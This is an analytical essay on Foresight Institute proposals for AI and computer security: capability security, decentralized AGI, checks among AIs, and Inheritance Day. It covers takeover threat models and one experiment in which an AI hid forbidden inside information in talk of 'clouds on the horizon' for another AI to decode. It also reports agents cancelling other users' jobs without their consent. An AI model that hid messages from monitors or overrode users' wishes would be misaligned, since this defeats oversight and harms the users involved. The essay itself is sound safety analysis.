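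They also say that balls don't come out of the urn clearly black. A technology may look grey to some people and silver to others, and a large, open community is more likely to notice the danger and work on it. This is a good reply for a technology that becomes dangerous slowly, but it doesn't help against a weapon that one person can use before anyone has a defence.

Peterson and her co-authors write that if 99 percent of people keep to voluntary safety rules, the rest of civilization can deal with the 1 percent who don't. Foresight had argued in its guidelines that even a 99.99 percent effective ban would fail. Both claims can be true only if defenders can contain the few who cheat. Bostrom's black ball is by definition a case where defenders can't contain them, and Peterson's view that offence is easier than defence makes such cases more plausible.

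The two sides are more similar than they seem, because the shield would also need near-universal monitoring, and even the freedom tag encrypts its data. They disagree mainly about who writes the rules and who can unseal the recordings. The three authors argue more convincingly about the danger of a single ruler, but their plan would be no easier to start, because a large country that refused to join would leave a gap in the shield just as it would in a world government.

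### Computers that limit the damage

An intruder who took over the shield could use it as a weapon. Peterson and her colleagues therefore treated computer security as a precondition for their other proposals, and called upgrading the electricity grid's software by far their most urgent recommendation.

On most personal computers, a program has traditionally run with all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a card game can read that person's letters. Capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, starts the program with no access and gives it a separate, unforgeable key for each thing it needs. The card game might get one key to its window on the screen and another to its file of scores. A malicious game could then damage the scores but would have no access to the letters.

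The paper's best example of secure software was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can use. It uses capabilities, and its developers proved mathematically that the code enforces the separation they had specified. According to the paper, it was also the only software that had withstood a full-scale simulated attack.

It is hard to get anyone to use such systems because trillions of dollars have been invested in existing software. Peterson and colleagues hoped for a "genetic takeover", a term borrowed from biology, in which the new system grows inside the old one, works alongside it and replaces it only after becoming widespread. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. Developers could, for instance, run the Linux operating system on top of seL4 and then move one function at a time to secure code.

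Cost can stop this process early. According to the 2017 paper, a security mechanism that reduces performance by 3 percent is already very unlikely to spread. A company with 100 servers would need about 103 to do the same work. Trustworthy hardware is far more expensive. The paper considers putting an open source processor on reprogrammable chips, with a different random layout on each, to defeat trap doors that a manufacturer might have hidden in them. That would take at least ten times as much hardware, so the company would need at least 1,000 servers. Ethereum, which gets its reliability from massive duplication, would take ten thousand times more again, or ten million servers. According to the paper, blockchains are valuable mainly as a hostile environment where insecure programs fail early and secure ones can grow.

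Small firms have little reason to pay even the 3 percent, because attackers usually prefer bigger targets. Buterin has suggested making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That could give small firms a reason to pay, since the three extra servers might cost less than the added legal risk.

Peterson told Wiblin about a more drastic idea from someone she did not name. The NSA would announce that it was going to publish its entire stock of software flaws in ten years, giving everyone that long to abandon Windows, Apple's systems and other insecure software. The deadline would create pressure to switch that the market does not. But Peterson and her co-authors also predicted that after a major breach, frightened organizations would put more effort into familiar methods that do not work. If they reacted to the deadline in the same way,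 publication would expose any insecure software they still used. Telling manufacturers about the flaws first would be safer, but they would probably issue patches, which would remove the pressure to start again with secure software.

### Does a proof hold against a smarter attacker?

Peterson and colleagues claimed that formally proven security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, and so would hold even against AGI. This is logically correct, because if a proof shows that no possible input can make a program release a secret, even a more intelligent attacker cannot find one that does.

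The guarantee covers only what the developers proved. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its formal model describes, which the developers concede is not strictly true. A secure foundation also doesn't protect a faulty program running on it, as in the DAO theft, where Ethereum itself worked as designed.

People are also a weakness. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence on a secure, isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. Peterson and her co-authors found it implausible that handlers would be so gullible, but they could not rule it out and suggested experiments. Intelligence therefore still matters, because a smarter attacker is better at finding where the assumptions behind a security proof fail. Proofs are still valuable because they close off some routes of attack completely, which leaves defenders fewer to watch.

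### The 2017 forecast in 2026

Peterson told Wiblin that AI would be able to probe software for flaws automatically in 2017 or two or three years later. Attackers could then take down the computers that food, water and electricity supplies depend on. The forecast was plausible, since a system called Mayhem had found and fixed software flaws by itself in a 2016 contest.

AI tools can now find software flaws, but this has not led to catastrophe. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that organizations were racing to patch flaws found by AI tools before hackers could use them. Patching in haste can itself cause failures. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all had technical problems. The director of national intelligence attributed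 the NSA's outage to such patching. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

Peterson had compared patching to mending a pail that keeps rusting through in new places. The events of 2026 partly support her. Organizations responded to a more hostile environment by patching faster, much as she and her co-authors had predicted, and the patching caused breakdowns. But AI also helps defenders. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes AI systems as getting better at both finding and patching flaws. If developers can find nearly all the flaws before releasing a program, the program may stay secure. Peterson's better argument is that a patch removes one flaw but leaves the program with the same excessive permissions, whereas capabilities limit the damage from flaws that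 nobody has found.

AI developers can also favour defence by choosing who gets their strongest tools. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives approved defenders an advantage, as Peterson wanted, but it lets one company decide who counts as a defender. In 2009 she expected the successful defences to be open. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open source software may find it harder to qualify than a large security firm.

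## Decentralization and the control of advanced AI

Secure computers and an active shield would limit the harm an AGI could do, but they leave open who should control AGI and whether there should be only one. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues argued for many AGIs in different hands. They were responding to Bostrom, who thought that the first AGI might improve so suddenly that it could take over the world. In his view, the most important task was therefore to give it the right goal. Their case against relying on that plan has four premises:

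1. Civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines.
2. It mostly serves human interests because it runs largely on voluntary exchange, which tends to benefit some people and harm nobody.
3. Anyone able to set the first AGI's goals could instead prevent it from taking over and spread its abilities widely.
4. Many AGIs serving different ends could keep one another in check.

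They concluded that people should strengthen and defend civilization, and stop trying to design a single system to replace it.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

The first premise comes from a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988. An experimenter puts something in a box, passes problems in through a window, and offers rewards for solving them. Algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person will solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization more still. By this measure, civilization is far more intelligent than any individual. Peterson and colleagues added that large companies and governments are superintelligences too. Because civilization has survived conflicts among these institutions, Peterson and colleagues considered it already tested against something like AGI.

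Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had criticized this comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A company does better than any individual at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go little better than its strongest employee. Companies can't think faster than their employees, and they rarely improve the way they think. Their employees would also object to a plan that killed everyone. An AI might run much faster, rewrite its own algorithms and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

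Speed matters most for the balance of power. If one project is two months ahead of its nearest rival and its AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, those two months would give the AI the equivalent of about 167 years of thought, a lead no company has ever had.

Peterson and colleagues responded briefly to Yudkowsky's essay. They conceded that human speed limits institutions on some tasks, but thought institutions similar enough to superintelligences to compare their risks. This argument may justify calling civilization a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that civilization could contain an AGI, because the abilities that institutions lack are the ones that would let an AGI escape control.

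### Voluntary exchange

Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Voluntary trades tend to meet this standard, because people usually agree to a trade only if they expect to gain. Peterson and colleagues argued that laws and customs have gradually shifted human dealings from force towards consent. They described civilization as having a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions as a plant grows towards light, rather than an overall goal. They thought the lack of a single goal made civilization safer, since it has to accommodate people who want different things.

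But consent protects only the people who are asked for it. A sale may benefit a factory and its customers while the factory's smoke harms the neighbours. The three authors allowed for this by saying that civilization improves "imperfectly". Duettmann (2025), in *Skim the Manual*, a chapter of her updated version of *Gaming the Future*, acknowledges that pollution still damages health and livelihoods, but points out that about nine in ten people lived in extreme poverty around 1820, compared with one in ten in 2015. This is good evidence that the system has served most people, although they had labour to sell throughout that period.

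In *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's original book, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson write that everyone has reason to respect voluntary rules while each participant is small compared with the rest. If one participant becomes nearly as large as everyone else combined, as an AGI that improved suddenly could, the rules may collapse.

### Steering one AGI and stopping the others

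Bostrom's plan requires someone to work out what people really want. His best-known warning is of an AGI that is told to make paperclips and converts most of the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He also suggested a more modest AI for limited tasks, but called even this "insanely difficult", and Peterson and colleagues agreed. They expected AGI to arrive before philosophers had settled questions that have divided people for thousands of years.

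Their alternative was to use whatever control developers have over the first AGI to stop it from seizing power. Different parties would then deploy its abilities at the same time, for many purposes. They compared this to Drexler's proposal for highly capable systems restricted to particular kinds of problem.

The plan simplifies the problem of controlling an AI's goals, because "do not take over" is easier to specify than "do what is best for humanity". Developers would still have to decide what counts as coercion and build an AGI that reliably avoids it.

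A bigger difficulty is that a laboratory that controls its own AGI doesn't control anyone else's. Peterson and colleagues expected knowledge of how to build AGIs to spread rapidly, and thought some people would build their own and release them. Their best reply is that by then many other AGIs would be available to contain a dangerous one. Containment would work only if those AGIs were about as capable as the dangerous one and ran on secure computers. It would also require the first developer to give up its lead, perhaps to rivals it fears.

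Spreading the means of building AGI would be easier before anyone has such a lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

Peterson and colleagues also agreed with Bostrom that a gradual arrival of AGI would be safer but that a sudden one was more likely. This weakens their case considerably, because their first two premises fit a gradual arrival, in which institutions have time to adapt and many parties acquire AGI at about the same time. If AGI arrives suddenly, their case depends almost entirely on the third premise, that whoever builds the first AGI can restrain it and will choose to share it.

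### Dictators and constitutions

Peterson and her co-authors called a unitary takeover a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. For centuries political philosophers had asked who should rule. Karl Popper argued in 1945 that this was the wrong question, because it assumed there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and her co-authors thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky were repeating this mistake by trying to construct a perfect dictator.

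The objection works against anyone who wants one AGI to rule, but it is weaker against someone who only expects that to happen. A person who thinks a takeover is likely has good reason to work on the AGI's goals, even while hoping to prevent the takeover.

Peterson's own remarks suggest why she distrusts concentrated power. In a seminar with Miller and Duettmann, summarized in *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, she warned that it was becoming cheaper to monitor and control populations, so rulers could stop freedom movements early. Encryption promised "freedom for bits", she said, but people also needed freedom for atoms. She was talking about people misusing existing technology, not about AGI. Duettmann, speaking for herself, made a related point about AI in a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?* She argued that values have developed because different groups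 tried different ways of living, and that a single controller could fix one set of values permanently.

Peterson and her two co-authors took the United States Constitution as their model for an alternative. Its framers had to create an institution more powerful than any person and staff it with people they did not fully trust. They gave different bodies the power to obstruct one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. Peterson and her colleagues called this approach "depessimizing", meaning avoiding the worst outcomes instead of seeking the best. They judged that the Constitution had kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years and much of it since, and also named the Swiss and British constitutions as successes.

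They admitted that the framers knew a great deal about human nature and political history, while nobody has comparable knowledge of AGIs. The framers also did not have to plan for an official who could make a million copies of himself. Checks and balances mainly protect people who already have some power. The Constitution restrained presidents and legislators while allowing slavery for more than seventy years. A balance among AGIs might likewise be stable without protecting the people who depend on it.

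### Would AIs check one another?

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, its co-chair Sam Altman expected a large number of AIs to hold back the few that people misused, and thought this likelier than a single AI becoming vastly more powerful than everything else. Peterson and her co-authors quoted him in support of their fourth premise, but AIs could also combine against people.

The online version of the Foresight Institute chapter treats this possibility as serious and describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft. They told it not to reveal the information but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI worked out the hidden message and changed its investment decision. The chapter also cites work by Andrew Critch and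 colleagues suggesting that AIs able to inspect each other's code could cooperate where people would not. This might make agreements more reliable, but might also let AIs "out-cooperate" humans.

Their main answer is to combine six ways of keeping an agent to its task: choosing it carefully, inspecting its workings, limiting its powers, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. For example, limiting an AI's access won't stop it from misusing the access it needs, but monitoring the results might. But hidden messages undermine both inspection and monitoring, and the authors admit that people may have to "grow into" a system that can handle such behaviour.

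Even without a conspiracy, many AIs may not provide many independent checks. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents, with up to eight jobs for each group to complete. Groups running the model Sol finished 6.00 jobs on average. They finished 5.12 when all nine agents also saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different number, which helped the agents make different choices. If AIs built on one model tend to make the same choice, a group of them guarding a system may all overlook the same attack.

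*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared central and divided control directly in a larger experiment, testing five AI models in 77 scenarios where several users needed a shared resource. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, in the clinic, as the percentage of patients handled successfully.

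| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, patient's facts spread over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| Clinic, all facts given in one call | 83.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and travel, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

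Peterson and colleagues had already accepted that divided power would be slower and less efficient, so these results don't refute them. The experiment measured how well agents shared resources, not whether they could stop an AI from seizing power. But some of the failures would be dangerous in a system where AIs watch one another, because an AI that sees an attack must also act to stop it. In the computing task, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the clinic task with scattered facts, some agent had all the relevant facts in 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient in time.

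The experiment is also relevant to the claim that voluntary dealings serve everyone best. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it, although the interference overrode some users' wishes.

The remedies are more encouraging for decentralization. When every clinic agent was given stricter rules about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent under a coordinator. In the programming task, Opus 5 agents that knew which work had priority did about as well without a leader as with one. A shared set of rules can therefore replace a central decision-maker, at least among agents willing to follow them. But the researchers wrote these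 rules, and rival owners of AGIs would have to agree on rules themselves.

### People whose labour has lost its value

Voluntary exchange helps only people who have something to offer. Most people live by selling their skills, and Peterson and colleagues expected those skills to have little or no economic value once AGI was widespread. Civilization could then stay peaceful and decentralized but no longer serve most people.

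The 2022 book offers a more hopeful view, based on comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than an AI at everything can gain by specializing in what they do least badly and trading for the rest. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a large gain. If an AI can do a day's bookkeeping for ten cents, nobody will pay a human much more than that for the same work.

The 2017 paper proposed Inheritance Day, an idea from *Engines of Creation*, as a remedy. On a chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, as permanent property they could sell. This would happen only once, so people born later would depend on what their parents or others passed on to them.

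The purpose is to give everyone some capital before wages disappear. Peterson and her co-authors cited Robin Hanson's description of an economy that doubles in weeks. If an economy doubled every month, a $100 investment that kept pace would grow to about $410,000 in a year. Even a small holding could support someone in such an economy, but a person with no capital would get none of the growth.

They chose space because taking property from its present owners would provoke opposition. They also rejected letting the first settler claim each resource, since people would waste effort racing to get there. According to the Coase theorem, if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will put resources to efficient use whoever owns them at the start. But because people could still sell their shares for far too little, they wanted a trust to hold most of each share and release it gradually,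 as wealthy parents do for young children. As one precedent for distributing assets widely, they cited Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers when the government privatized state companies.

Nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be. Two people can divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose, but billions of people who value asteroids and distant stars differently need a far more complex method. The law is also unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, and the closing chapter of the Foresight Institute book leaves property rights in space to future negotiation.

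Timing may be a more pressing problem. Wages could collapse before anyone can use resources in space, and claims to those resources may not cover people's immediate living expenses. A basic income could fill the gap, and the authors considered the two policies compatible. Most importantly, someone has to enforce the claims. A powerful AGI could ignore property titles unless others were able to stop it, which is why Drexler's original proposal relied on active shields. Inheritance Day would therefore depend on an existing balance of power, which it could make fairer.

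### From many AIs to agreed limits

The 2022 book's strongest new argument is that the first-strike problem, which also threatens the active shield, could arise before any AGI exists. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, a government could strike first merely because it believes a rival will soon have an AGI capable of taking over the world, even if AGI is impossible. Even a project to build one benevolent AGI could start a war, because rivals would have to trust its builders. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson therefore want to make a takeover by a single entity implausible from the start.

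They also separate intelligence from the means of violence. They argue that an AI's goals would not matter if it could get what it wanted only with people's consent. In practice, this moves the burden from designing the AI's goals to securing every weapon and computer it might exploit.

A race to develop advanced AI creates pressure to neglect safety, even if nobody attacks. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 Foresight meeting that Peterson attended, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wanted developers to coordinate so that competition would not have this effect.

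OpenAI has since moved in that direction. The 2017 paper described it as a decentralizing project, a foundation with $1 billion in pledges that would develop AI and distribute it widely for safety. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the limits could loosen as safeguards improved, and that developers would have to show their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

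In its statement, OpenAI still credits competition among developers with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but Altman no longer treats a large number of AIs as sufficient protection. He and Brockman warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a problem for Peterson's fourth premise, because AGIs could restrain one another and still leave people unable to understand or direct any of them.

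An agreement among rivals does not require a single ruler, so it could fit a decentralized approach. In her 2025 interview, Duettmann described a similar arrangement in which many parties agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop and enforce the agreement together through encrypted monitoring. Such an agreement would also be a partial form of relinquishment, and Peterson told Congress in 2003 that when law-abiding countries hold back, others take the lead. Rivals would therefore need a way to verify compliance. The 2022 book suggests that developers could test their own models against shared standards and send outside evaluators only the results, without revealing how the models work. It acknowledges that such methods were still too expensive for large-scale use.
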